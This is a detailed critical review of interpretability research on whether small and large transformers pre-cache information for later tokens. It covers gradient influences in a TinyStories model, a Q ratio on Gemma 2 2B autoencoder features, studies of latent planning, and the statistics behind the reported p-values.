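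A probe can still work well after a feature's direction has rotated modestly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe prompts on distilled models, which are trained on another model's output. Directions in these models had typically rotated by 30° to 35°. A 30° rotation should leave a probe with 87% of its separation between the two classes, but the original probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation seems to have been at right angles to the probe's direction, where changes don't affect its output. Distillation starts from a model that already has the feature, so directions may rotate much more early in training from scratch.

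A single direction may also not fully describe a feature. If a model represents position along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, the mismatch covers only the part a straight line can capture, and the model may have learned the rest from a different signal. Conversely, if a "determiner" direction mainly detects the word "the", the influences describe how the model learned that word.

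Myopic and untied training avoid several of these difficulties, because researchers can train new probes on each model and compare the scores without needing a first-order approximation or a direction that stays the same throughout training. A conclusion is therefore stronger when these ablations and the influences agree, as they do on the useless squares in Othello.

### Two failed predictions about what models encode

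A 2026 forum post describes a test of the hypothesis that a model represents a feature if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token. The author trained small transformers in seven domains and published predictions for two of the domains before training the models.

The first of these domains was finding a path through a maze. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should not matter once the model is well along the path. The author predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one, but it scored 0.15 higher.

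The author then made an exception for input tokens, which attention may carry forward whether or not the model needs them. For records of website visits, the author therefore predicted that a probe could recover the size of the first request in a visit, which is in the input, but not a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute. The first prediction held, but the second failed. The probe's score for the count was 0.29 higher than on an untrained model, and still 0.22 higher after controlling for position.

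The failures count against the simple hypothesis, which Rofin and colleagues also reject. The failures don't test the gradient method, because the post measured no influences and included no myopic or untied models. Pre-cached or shared signals could explain both the starting cell and the running count, but so could a by-product of direct learning. Telling these apart would require retraining the maze model with the pre-cached and shared signals blocked. If the starting cell were still just as easy to recover, those signals would not be the explanation.

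## Part of speech, dependency and position in a four-layer story model

The rules of Othello determine which squares matter for the next move, but we have no such rule for deciding whether a good prediction of the next word in a story requires knowing that the current word is a determiner. In their language experiment, Rofin and colleagues therefore compared direct and pre-cached influence for part of speech, dependency labels and place in the story, instead of sorting features into useful and useless ones. Direct influence comes from the loss on the next token, and pre-cached influence comes from the losses on later tokens.

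### Training and labels

The texts came from the second version of TinyStories, which GPT-4 wrote. Eldan and Li (2023) created the original collection by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short stories in words that a three-year-old would understand. Each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words, to make the stories more varied.

The story model resembles GPT-2 but has four layers, with four attention heads each. Rofin and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on batches of 1,024 excerpts, each 64 tokens long. The training set had 256,000 excerpts, so training used each one about four times, for a total of about 66 million tokens. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

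The labels came from spaCy. When a word was split into several tokens, each token got the word's label. The ten most common part-of-speech tags and the ten most common dependency labels gave 20 features, each coded as 1 or 0. Position in the story, from 0 to 1, was the twenty-first feature. All probes were linear regressions and were scored by the correlation between predicted and true values.

The researchers calculated influences at ten positions, from 30 to 39, which gives 840 feature directions in each trained model. A token in this range has a fair amount of earlier context, and about two dozen or more later losses can influence its vector.

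### Direct and pre-cached influence by layer

For part of speech and dependency labels, direct influence was larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers. For place in the story, direct influence was larger in layer 1, pre-cached influence was larger in layers 2 and 3, and the two were close in layer 4.

Rofin and colleagues checked these differences with a Wilcoxon test. The test pairs the two influences on the same feature at the same position in the same trained model. It ranks the pairs by the size of the difference, then adds up the ranks of those in which direct influence is larger. The table gives that sum as a percentage of the total of all ranks, so 50% would mean neither influence tends to be larger.

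| Feature type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 59% | 64% | 62% | 75% |
| Dependency label | 66% | 73% | 74% | 87% |
| Place in the story | 81% | 20% | 26% | 60% |

All eight p-values for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels are below $10^{-7}$. The p-values for position in the story are $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ in layer 1, $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ in layer 2, $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ in layer 3 and 0.049 in layer 4.

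The percentages are based on assumed totals of 1,100 pairs for part of speech, 900 for dependency and 100 for place in the story, which reproduce the published p-values. With ten seeds and ten positions, these totals imply eleven part-of-speech features and nine dependency features instead of ten of each. One dependency label may have been counted as a part of speech, which would hardly change the results.

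The average influences, plotted with 95% confidence intervals, agree with the tests. For part of speech and dependency, the interval for direct influence lies entirely above the one for pre-cached influence at every layer. Rofin and colleagues describe the pre-cached influence on these features as much lower.

That is true of the averages, but individual cases vary a great deal. The part-of-speech percentage in layer 1 is only 59%, so pre-cached influence must have been larger in at least 254 of the 1,100 pairs. The averages also combine all the tags, and pre-caching may matter a good deal for some of them. Separate results for each tag would show whether it does.

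If layer 4 means the output of the last layer, as the paper's notation implies, pre-cached influence must be zero there, so the comparison tests only whether direct influence is positive. In that case, the two highest percentages for tags and labels, 75% and 87%, which come from this layer, are not evidence that pre-caching is unimportant. For place in the story, the result would mean that direct influence at the top of the model is barely distinguishable from zero.

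The informative comparisons are therefore in layers 1 to 3. The result for place in the story is most striking in layer 3. Later losses can influence the vector there through only one remaining attention step, yet pre-cached influence is still larger.

### Place in the story

Neither the model nor the probes can get a token's place in the story from the position vectors. Each probe works at a single position in the excerpt, where the position vector is always the same, so the probe must be using the content.

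The measurements mostly concern the middle of stories. According to Finke and colleagues, a TinyStories text has 175 words on average. In a story of 200 tokens, the 35th token of a 64-token excerpt can be anywhere from the 35th to the 171st token of the story, or 0.17 to 0.85 on the scale. That range excludes the first words and last lines, which are the easiest to recognize.

Some phrases still give the model clues about its position in a story. Finke and colleagues found "there was a little" in 28% of TinyStories texts and "from that day on" in 10%. The first typically introduces a character, and the second usually appears in an ending. To use such a phrase 20 tokens later, the model has to carry information forward through attention. Information about whether the characters have already solved their problem could help predict many words in the next few sentences, though it may not help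 much with the word after "the". This would explain why later losses favour the feature in layers 2 and 3.

Rofin and colleagues similarly interpret the feature as relating to high-level properties of the stories. But place in the story also correlates with simpler properties, such as how many characters the text has named and whether it now refers to them by pronouns. The model could be pre-caching information about any of these, and the probe for place in the story would pick it up.

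Labels for the plot would give a better test. Eldan and Li made a version of their collection that lists features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending for each story. Researchers could mark where the twist occurs, train a probe to tell whether it has already happened, and measure the influences on that feature. They may need a larger model to do this. Finke and colleagues trained probes for the topic, theme, style and narrative feature of their own stories. In their smallest model, which has the same number of layers and vector length as the story model, the probes often reached only half the accuracy of the best probes in their larger models.

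A second plot shows how the influences on place in the story change during training. Pre-cached influence starts to affect the feature only partway through, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit involving the feature develops at that point. They don't identify the circuit, but one could look for it by removing attention heads from models saved before and after the change and checking which removals make later tokens harder to predict.

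### The cost of blocking pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues also trained myopic versions of the model, in which later losses can't shape earlier vectors. Their loss was 3.29 ± 0.02, compared with 2.53 ± 0.10 for the normal models. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token, and 3.29 to a little under 4%. The gap appeared very early in training.

Myopic training raises the story model's loss by a surprisingly large amount. The increase is six times as large as the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 on texts of the same length. They also found that pre-caching matters more in larger models, yet the story model is far smaller than GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that the two studies seem to stop the gradients at different points. Wu and colleagues also trained on 4.6 million texts once each, whereas the story model was trained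 on a smaller set four times.

Repetition in the stories may be another reason. A model can predict a repeated name or phrase with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Like the solution to *Conditioned Majority*, this takes two attention steps. Rofin and colleagues point out that training can't directly teach a model such a mechanism without pre-caching. If the normal models learned it at different times, that could also explain why their losses vary more between seeds than those of the myopic models.

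According to the paper's heading for this experiment, coherent text generation requires pre-caching. The loss shows that pre-caching helps prediction considerably, but it doesn't measure coherence. Eldan and Li measured coherence by having GPT-4 grade stories their models had completed. Their model with four layers and vectors of only 64 numbers had a loss of 2.26 and scored 3.77 out of 10 for consistency with the story's beginning. Their losses aren't strictly comparable with the ones here, because their models had a longer context and used the first version of the data. Still, a loss of 2.53 makes it doubtful that even the normal story model writes coherent stories.

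### Can the model learn syntax without pre-caching?

Probes for most features did about as well on the myopic models as on the normal ones, despite the large difference in loss. From this and the low pre-cached influence on tags and labels, Rofin and colleagues concluded that simple syntax can be learned without pre-caching. Some steps in this argument are stronger than others.

**The tags as a measure of syntax.** A probe can often get a tag, or a common dependency label such as det, from the word alone, especially in stories with a small vocabulary. The sentences are also repetitive. Finke and colleagues found at least one of the hundred most common sequences of six part-of-speech tags in every TinyStories text, and about one such sequence per 38 words. The phrase ", there was a big cat" is an example. In sentences this regular, the word and its immediate neighbours will usually determine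 the dependency label too.

The myopic models may therefore do well on the probes because they preserve word identity, which doesn't depend on later losses. Probing the same models before training would show how much of the score comes from the words themselves. Finke and colleagues did this for their story labels and found that probes on a model with random weights kept about 40% of their relative accuracy. The figure could be much higher for part of speech.

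A harder test would use grammar that depends on distant words, such as the agreement in "The mother behind the cars approves". If myopic models predicted the right verb form as often as normal ones, we would have much better evidence that syntax doesn't need pre-caching.

Even if the probe scores are equal, pre-caching may have affected how the normal model learned the tags. Blocking pre-caching removes any help from later losses, but it also frees capacity for predicting the next token, and these two effects could cancel out for a given tag. Wu and colleagues found that myopic GPT-2 predicted the first tokens of a text better than normal GPT-2 did, and fell behind only as the text grew longer.

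More recent work supports the idea that the two signals compete. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with an extra token after every input token. The model predicts from the extra token, while the vector at the input token mainly stores information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 in models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. A control with the same computation but no separation of the two roles improved by 0.021 to 0.048, so most of the gain in the larger models came from the extra computation. Separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size. This small effect suggests that a vector does somewhat worse when it has to serve both purposes.

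The comparison by layer leaves out shared influence. For a determiner at position 35, direct influence comes from one loss, while shared influence can come from the losses at every position in the excerpt. Because "the" occurs so often, most of what the model learns about determiners probably comes from other occurrences of the word. In the Othello experiment, shared influence was about as large as direct influence even for the squares that affected the next move.

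So the result shows only that direct influence exceeds pre-cached influence, not that tags and labels develop mainly through direct influence. The shared part could include pre-caching at other positions, such as an earlier "the".

Myopic training closes this gap because it blocks pre-caching at every position. So the probe scores give better evidence than the influences do that the model can learn tags without pre-caching. The researchers didn't report a version of the story model with untied weights, which would have shown how much the tags depend on sharing weights between positions.

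A thousand training steps may be too few for slower mechanisms to develop. Eldan and Li trained a model with the same number of layers and the same vector length, and it reached a loss of 1.78, compared with 2.53 here. The shorter context accounts for some of the difference, but the story model had probably not finished learning.

Models seem to learn grammar early in training. In the runs that Eldan and Li graded, the grammar score levelled off before the scores for consistency and creativity. Adding layers also improved grammar less than consistency. With vectors of 128 numbers, going from two layers to four raised the grammar score from 6.43 to 6.91 and the consistency score from 4.75 to 6.60. This fits the view that basic grammar needs little exchange of information between positions and that following a story needs more.

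The grammar a model learns early may differ from what it uses later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 4 billion, 33 billion and about 3 trillion training tokens. The earlier features mostly detected particular words and word endings, and more abstract grammatical features came later. Even the first checkpoint had been trained on about 60 times as much text as the story model. Children's stories are much simpler than OLMo's training data, so the stages may occur at different token counts. Still, pre-cached influence on place in the story began only partway through a short run, and the same could happen for some grammatical features in a longer one.

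I think the evidence supports only the conclusion that a small model can learn to represent common word classes and grammatical labels in simple stories without pre-caching. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's heading that syntax does not need pre-caching. It is still unclear whether a small model can also learn, without pre-caching, grammar that requires combining information from several positions.

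### From influences to shares of a prediction

The results don't show how much of a prediction part of speech accounts for in each layer. Suppose the direct, pre-cached and shared influences on "determiner" at one position are 6, 2 and 4. Their sum, 12, is in squared units of the feature, not in logits or probabilities, and every feature has its own total.

The influences on part of speech, dependency and place in the story are therefore not parts of one whole. In this example, leaving out the shared influence would also raise the direct share from 50% to 75% without any change in the feature.

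A large influence also doesn't mean that the finished model uses the feature. The layer percentages summarize how consistently one influence exceeds the other, so they can even less be read as shares of a prediction.

Calculating shares would require measurements on the finished models but no further training. To measure contributions, researchers could fit all 21 feature directions jointly to the vectors after layer 4 and split the next token's logit among them. They would have to report the remainder separately and state how they divided the overlap between tags and labels. For layers 1 to 3, they would first have to carry each part through the remaining layers.

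To measure how much the model's predictions depend on each kind of label, researchers could erase all the part-of-speech tags from the vectors at one layer and position, run the rest of the model, and record how much the next-token loss rises. They would do the same for the dependency labels, and then for both together. If the loss rose by 0.30 without part of speech, 0.25 without dependency and 0.35 without either, then part of speech would account for 0.10 beyond dependency, dependency would account for 0.05 beyond part of speech, and the two would share the remaining 0.20.

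Each erasure would need a control that removes random directions with the same variance. Repeating the procedure at all four layers and for all ten seeds would measure how much the next-token prediction depends on each category at each layer. Readers might mistake the influences for this measurement.

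## Immediate and later effects of a feature in a finished model

To measure influences, researchers have to train a model twice, which takes too much compute for a large one. With a finished model, they can instead delete a feature at one position and compare the change in the next prediction with the change in later ones. Rofin and colleagues expressed this comparison as a ratio, Q, and calculated it for thousands of features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

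### The ratio Q

The first step is to measure how far a whole prediction moves, not just the probability of one word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ before the deletion and $p'_k$ the probability afterwards, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

Suppose the model gives "bill" a probability of 0.7 and "law" 0.3, and the deletion moves both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. The divergence is zero if the deletion changes nothing. It equals the average rise in loss on text whose words occur with the original probabilities.

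Let $i$ be the position where we delete the feature, and $d_j$ the divergence between the two predictions of token $j$. Then

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

In the table, we apply this to the five tokens of "Janet will back the bill", using invented numbers. We delete one feature at "Janet", either the one for proper nouns or the one that marks Janet as a politician.

| Predicted token | Without "proper noun" | Without "politician" |
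|---|---|---|
| will | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| back | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| bill | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Sum from "back" on | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.25 | 5 |

Both features have the same total effect on the later predictions. Q is 20 times as high for "politician" only because deleting that feature hardly changes the prediction of "will". A high Q can therefore mean a strong later effect or a weak immediate one.

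Both runs use the same text, even where the edited model would have predicted a different word. The deletion can therefore affect later predictions only through attention, and Q does not include any effect a feature has on later text by changing which word comes next. The immediate change includes everything that later layers do with the feature at "Janet", so it is not a direct effect in the layer-skipping sense.

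### From Q to influence

Q measures two kinds of dependence. Rofin and colleagues argue that, near the end of training, it also approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Pre-cached influence is how far losses at later positions push the model towards the feature, and direct influence is how far the next-token loss does.

Their argument starts from the fact that both influences pass through the same vector $r$. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of $r$ with respect to the weights, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of the relevant loss with respect to $r$, where $c$ is either direct or pre-cached. If the feature's value differs from its final value by $\Delta$, the influence is

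$$I_c = \Delta\, w^\top J J^\top g_c$$

The proof then treats $JJ^\top$ as a single number, which cancels when we divide one influence by the other. This leaves the ratio of $\Delta\langle w, g_c \rangle$ for the two losses. Each term approximates how much the loss rises when the feature moves by a small $\Delta$. If the model fits the data perfectly, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence, and the ratio becomes Q.

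Assuming small changes does less harm than one might expect. Near a perfect fit, the loss grows with the square of the change, so the linear estimate is about twice the true rise. This error affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. But the test on Gemma deletes a feature at the token where it is most active, which is not a small change.

The assumption of a perfect fit is stronger. No real language model fits perfectly, and without a perfect fit a deletion can lower the loss on the actual text. An influence can then be negative, but a KL divergence never is, so Q can't be used to detect when later losses work against a feature.

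The step with $JJ^\top$ also needs an assumption that the proof doesn't state. $JJ^\top$ is a matrix, and it cancels only if it leaves the direction of $w$ unchanged. Suppose $r$ has two numbers, the feature is the first, and later losses depend only on the second:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad g_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad g_{\text{pre-cached}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

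Deleting the feature has no effect on later predictions, so Q is zero. But the weights that set the second number also affect the first, so training on the later losses still changes the feature, and the ratio of influences is 0.5.

Rofin and colleagues point out that even if all the assumptions hold, Q describes only the region around the finished model. A feature could have developed mainly through later losses and still have a low Q now. Q also leaves out shared influence. Q is safest to read as a comparison of immediate and later dependence, and only tentatively as evidence about training.

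### The test on Gemma 2 2B

The features came from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 15. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues collected texts that strongly activate it from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, and dropped texts that were too similar. They set the feature to zero at its most active token, compared the predictions over the ten tokens that follow, and averaged Q over the texts. They excluded features whose removal changed the predictions by less than 0.05 in total, which left 14,565. Because the window is so short, a feature whose effect appears only 20 tokens later would get a low Q or be excluded.

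The table shows some of the lowest and highest values, with two features picked at random from the middle of the range.

| Description of the feature | Q |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| French pronouns and their conjugations | 0.006 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Articles and determiners before nouns | 0.013 |
| Events or gatherings | 0.227 |
| Poverty and marginalized communities | 0.663 |
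| Colons or punctuation marks | 756.9 |
| Software licences and permissions | 1,853.5 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,710.8 |

Many of the features at both ends concern code. To test this pattern, the researchers classed a feature as formal if its description related to code, maths, syntax or text structure. They fitted a log-normal distribution to Q for each group, which assumes that the logarithm of Q follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5.1 in Q for formal features and about 3.4 for the others.

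Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks such as parsing code require pre-caching. That could explain the high values of Q, but uneven predictability could produce both the high and the low values. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain, and deleting a feature hardly changes a prediction that is already certain. Q becomes very large when the next token is almost certain, because the immediate change in the denominator is close to zero, and Q is close to zero when the later tokens are almost certain. For the feature with a Q of 13,710.8, a total change of 1 over the window would imply an immediate change of 0.00007.

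Averaging Q across texts makes this worse. If nine texts have a Q of 0.5 and a tenth has a Q of 10,000, the average is about 1,000. Dividing the average later change by the average immediate change would give a more stable figure.

The edit may also change more than the feature, because the researchers replaced the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is only approximate. Unless their code corrects for the difference, part of every measured change comes from the reconstruction error.

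### Labels written by other models

GPT-4o-mini generated descriptions of the 14,565 features. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, then labelled each description yes or no for whether it was related to code or maths, and again for whether it was related to syntax or text structure. It received only the descriptions, so it could not correct wrong ones. No person checked what the features respond to.

Random mistakes would reduce the difference between the two groups, so they are unlikely to have created it. The breadth of the formal group is a bigger problem for conclusions about grammar. The group includes both determiners and web development, and the researchers give the spread only for the whole group, so the figure of 1.63 can't show that grammatical features have unusually varied effects.

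A second test relied less on the descriptions. The researchers strengthened each feature while the model generated 64 short texts, then counted the punctuation marks and had Llama 3.1 8B judge which texts were code. Strengthening features with a high Q produced more code and punctuation than average, but strengthening those with a low Q did not. When the researchers split the features at the median amount of code, the standard deviations were 1.479 ± 0.030 and 1.428 ± 0.020. For punctuation, they were 1.519 ± 0.025 and 1.351 ± 0.022. Both differences are in the same direction as the earlier one, between 1.63 and 1.23, but much smaller.

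### Articles and determiners

Deleting the "An" feature changes the next prediction about 90 times as much as all later predictions in the window combined. For the feature that covers articles and determiners in general, the factor is about 77. This makes sense because "an" requires the next word to start with a vowel sound, and that restriction no longer applies once the word is in the text.

The result fits the story model, where direct influence on parts of speech was larger than pre-cached influence. But these two features are in the list because their Q is extreme, and other features for determiners may have higher values. One of them responds to a single word, so it is weak evidence about determiners as a category.

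### Preparing for later tokens or reusing what helps now

Researchers disagree about how much models pre-cache and how much they rely on breadcrumbs, features that help with the next token and happen to help later too. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that the answer depended on the task. In their artificial task, ordinary training led to pre-caching even when each stored value had only about a 10% chance of being needed. On ordinary text, myopic training preserved about 94% of the reduction in loss that GPT-2 normally gets from earlier tokens.

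They also tested whether preparing for later tokens makes the next prediction worse. A second GPT-2 took all its information about earlier tokens from the finished normal model, so it only had to predict the next token. This lowered its loss by only 0.02. Monea and colleagues found a gain of about the same size, not counting the gain from extra computation, when they used separate vectors for storage and prediction. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but both suggest that preparing for later tokens interferes only slightly with predicting the next one.

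Wu and colleagues' evidence that pre-caching matters more in larger models comes from Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Blocking pre-caching hurt performance more as model size increased from 70 million parameters upwards. However, these models had already been trained normally, so some of the loss in performance may come from disrupting existing mechanisms.

Rofin and colleagues also used Q to test whether pre-caching explains why researchers can read future tokens from a model's vectors. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the main directions the maps used. Features with a high Q aligned less closely at every distance, the opposite of what we would expect if pre-cached features supplied the information about future tokens.

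The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that being able to read a future token is not a sign of pre-caching, but weaker evidence that models don't prepare. A feature that records an open bracket may be essential when the model has to close it, but of little use for predicting the word exactly three tokens ahead. The problems with Q's denominator also affect this comparison.

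### Later evidence on planning

Under the stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model counts as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation causes it both to write the word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Such a representation helps with the next token, so its influence could be mainly direct. A model could therefore plan without pre-caching, or the reverse.

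In their simplest case, the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so choosing "an" requires information about the noun. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". In the models that succeeded, deleting features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Where models failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features by five did not. So although the "An" feature in Gemma acts almost entirely on the next word, a model may have produced "an" because of a noun it had not yet written.

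Researchers have used rhymes to test for planning over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". Claude represented "rabbit" before starting the second line, and suppressing that representation made it write a line ending in "habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Gemma also ended its line with "habit", but features for the word had a causal effect only just before the model wrote it.

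Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B planned only some of the time on programming tasks. While predicting a comma in a sorting command, it already had a feature that promoted the "1" needed later in the command. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket without writing the "1". This suggests planning, but closing the bracket would remove the "1" whatever the feature was for. Q avoids this ambiguity by keeping the text fixed.

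Larger models don't necessarily plan rhymes either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the vector at the end of the first line with one from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, though the estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although a probe could read the rhyme there. Replacing the vector at the rhyming word itself did change the rhyme, so these models apparently look back at that word when they produce the rhyme.

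*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, describes implicit planning as pervasive and reports that its measures of planning increase with model size and instruction tuning. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. The paper's interventions worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break in only some. We would also expect an effect at the last word if a model looks back to that word instead of planning ahead.

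Language models show little sign of long-range planning in ordinary text. Ma and Rui found that probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared further ahead.

The story model is far smaller than the Qwen models that always chose "a", so whatever it computes for later tokens is probably simpler than a planned word.

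## How certain the layer-by-layer estimates are

Each layer's figure is an average over particular texts, words and training runs, so a different selection would have given a somewhat different figure. The story-model study by Rofin and colleagues has only ten training runs, which can't provide as much evidence as some of its p-values imply. Those p-values, for the difference between direct and pre-cached influence, go down to $1.1 \times 10^{-80}$.

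### What an interval covers

If we repeated a study many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true mean. The intervals account only for uncertainty from things that varied among the measurements.

| Source of variation | In the story-model study | Does the interval for a layer's mean cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Ten runs | Yes, but not fully if every pair of influences counts as a separate observation |
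| Position | 30 to 39 in a 64-token excerpt | Only within this range |
| Tag or label | The most common ones | Only among these |
| Texts | Excerpts from one collection of stories | Only as far as the excerpts differ between runs |
| Fitted direction | A separate probe for each run, layer and position | Random error in the fit, but not an error all the probes share |
| Tagger errors | One tagger, spaCy | No |
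| Method | One definition of influence | No |

spaCy makes the same mistakes on a given text in every run. Its errors therefore push all ten runs the same way, and the interval can be narrow around the wrong value. The same is true of the fitted direction if the model represents a feature along a curve, since every linear probe will then miss part of it.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much an average would vary by resampling the data we already have. With ten measurements, it works like this:

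1. Draw ten values from the ten, with replacement, so that some values appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the averages and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

If the measurements are the whole numbers from 2 to 11, the average is 6.5 and the interval runs from about 4.7 to 8.3.

The procedure assumes that the measurements are independent. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives an example of what goes wrong when they aren't. A butterfly lands on one plant species and lays 50 eggs, then does the same on another. Treating each egg as an independent choice gives a 50% preference for the first plant, with an interval from 40% to 60%. But the butterfly made only two choices, and counting landings instead widens the interval to between 1% and 99%.

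### The signed-rank test in steps

To see how the Wilcoxon signed-rank test produces a p-value, suppose the direct influences on four features are 5, 3, 9 and 2, and the pre-cached influences are 1, 4, 2 and 0.

1. Subtract each pre-cached influence from the direct one. The differences are 4, −1, 7 and 2.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The ranks are 3, 1, 4 and 2.
3. Add the ranks of the positive differences, which gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 out of a possible 10.
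4. Work out how often chance alone would give a sum at least that high if each sign were a coin toss. Of the 16 possible patterns of signs, two do, so the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

With many pairs, nobody needs to list the patterns. For $n$ pairs, chance gives rank sums that closely follow a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{n(n+1)}{4}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24}}$$

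For place in the story at layer 1, Rofin and colleagues report a rank sum of 4,080. With 100 pairs, the mean is 2,525 and the standard deviation is 291, so

$$z = \frac{4080 - 2525}{291} \approx 5.3$$

A value this far above the mean has a one-sided probability of about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is the published p-value.

The published table doesn't list the number of pairs, but the same calculation supports the inferred totals of 1,100 for part of speech and 900 for dependency. Ten tags at ten positions in ten runs would give 1,000 pairs. The rank sum for part of speech at layer 1 is 358,640. With 1,000 pairs, that would imply $z = 11.9$ and a p-value of about $10^{-32}$, but with 1,100 it gives exactly the published p-value of $5.8 \times 10^{-8}$. For dependency labels at layer 1, 1,000 pairs would give a p-value of 0.02, while 900 give the published $9.4 \times 10^{-18}$.

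### Why 1,100 pairs are not 1,100 observations

The coin-toss step assumes that the signs are independent, but the 110 part-of-speech pairs from one run come from a single network, with one set of starting weights and one sequence of training batches. If later losses have an unusually strong effect in that run, many of its pairs will shift together. The tags are also linked by definition, since a token tagged as a noun can't also be tagged as a verb.

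We can estimate how much this matters. If each run supplies $m$ pairs and their signed ranks have an average correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the rank sum grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The table shows how this would affect the three $z$ values at layer 1. The correlations are hypothetical, because estimating the real ones would require the results for each run.

| Correlation within a run | Part of speech (110 pairs per run) | Dependency label (90 pairs) | Place in the story (10 pairs) |
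|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as the published test assumes | 5.3 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Part of speech has the most pairs, but its result is the most vulnerable to correlation between them. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce its $z$ to 1.5, a p-value of about 0.06. The result for place in the story holds up better at any given correlation, but its ten pairs are probably more correlated because they measure the same feature at neighbouring positions.

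### Ten runs and twelve tests

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to average the differences within each run and apply the signed-rank test to the ten averages. The ten averages can have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of signs, only one of which is all positive. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/1,024, or about 0.001, however large the differences are.

There are also twelve tests, one for each of the three feature types at each of the four layers. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12 = 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, even when the tests are correlated, as they surely are here.

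With ten runs, the p-value is below 0.0042 only if the ranks of the runs with differences in the opposite direction add up to at most 2. This happens when all ten runs agree, or when the only exception is the run with the smallest or second-smallest difference. A sum of 2 gives a p-value of 3/1,024, or 0.0029.

The result for place in the story at layer 4 has a published p-value of 0.049, which misses the corrected threshold even if all 100 pairs count as independent. Rofin and colleagues also report p-values for both directions of every test. Choosing a direction after seeing the table requires doubling the smaller one, which here gives 0.098. Averaging by run could bring this result under the threshold only if the runs agreed with each other much better than the positions within a run do.

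The other eleven results could remain significant when tested on run averages, but we can't tell from the published rank sums. At layer 1, the ranks that count against direct influence on place in the story add up to 5,050 − 4,080 = 970. If they are spread thinly over the ten runs, every run's average may still favour direct influence, which would give a p-value of 1/1,024. But if one run had the ten largest differences, all in the opposite direction, it would account for 955 of the 970, and the p-value would be 43/1,024, or 0.042, which is ten times the threshold.

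For tags and labels, passing the test at layer 4 would mean little, because pre-cached influence is probably zero there by construction. Leaving out that layer reduces the number of tests to nine and raises the threshold to 0.0056. A result could then pass with opposing ranks that add up to as much as 3.

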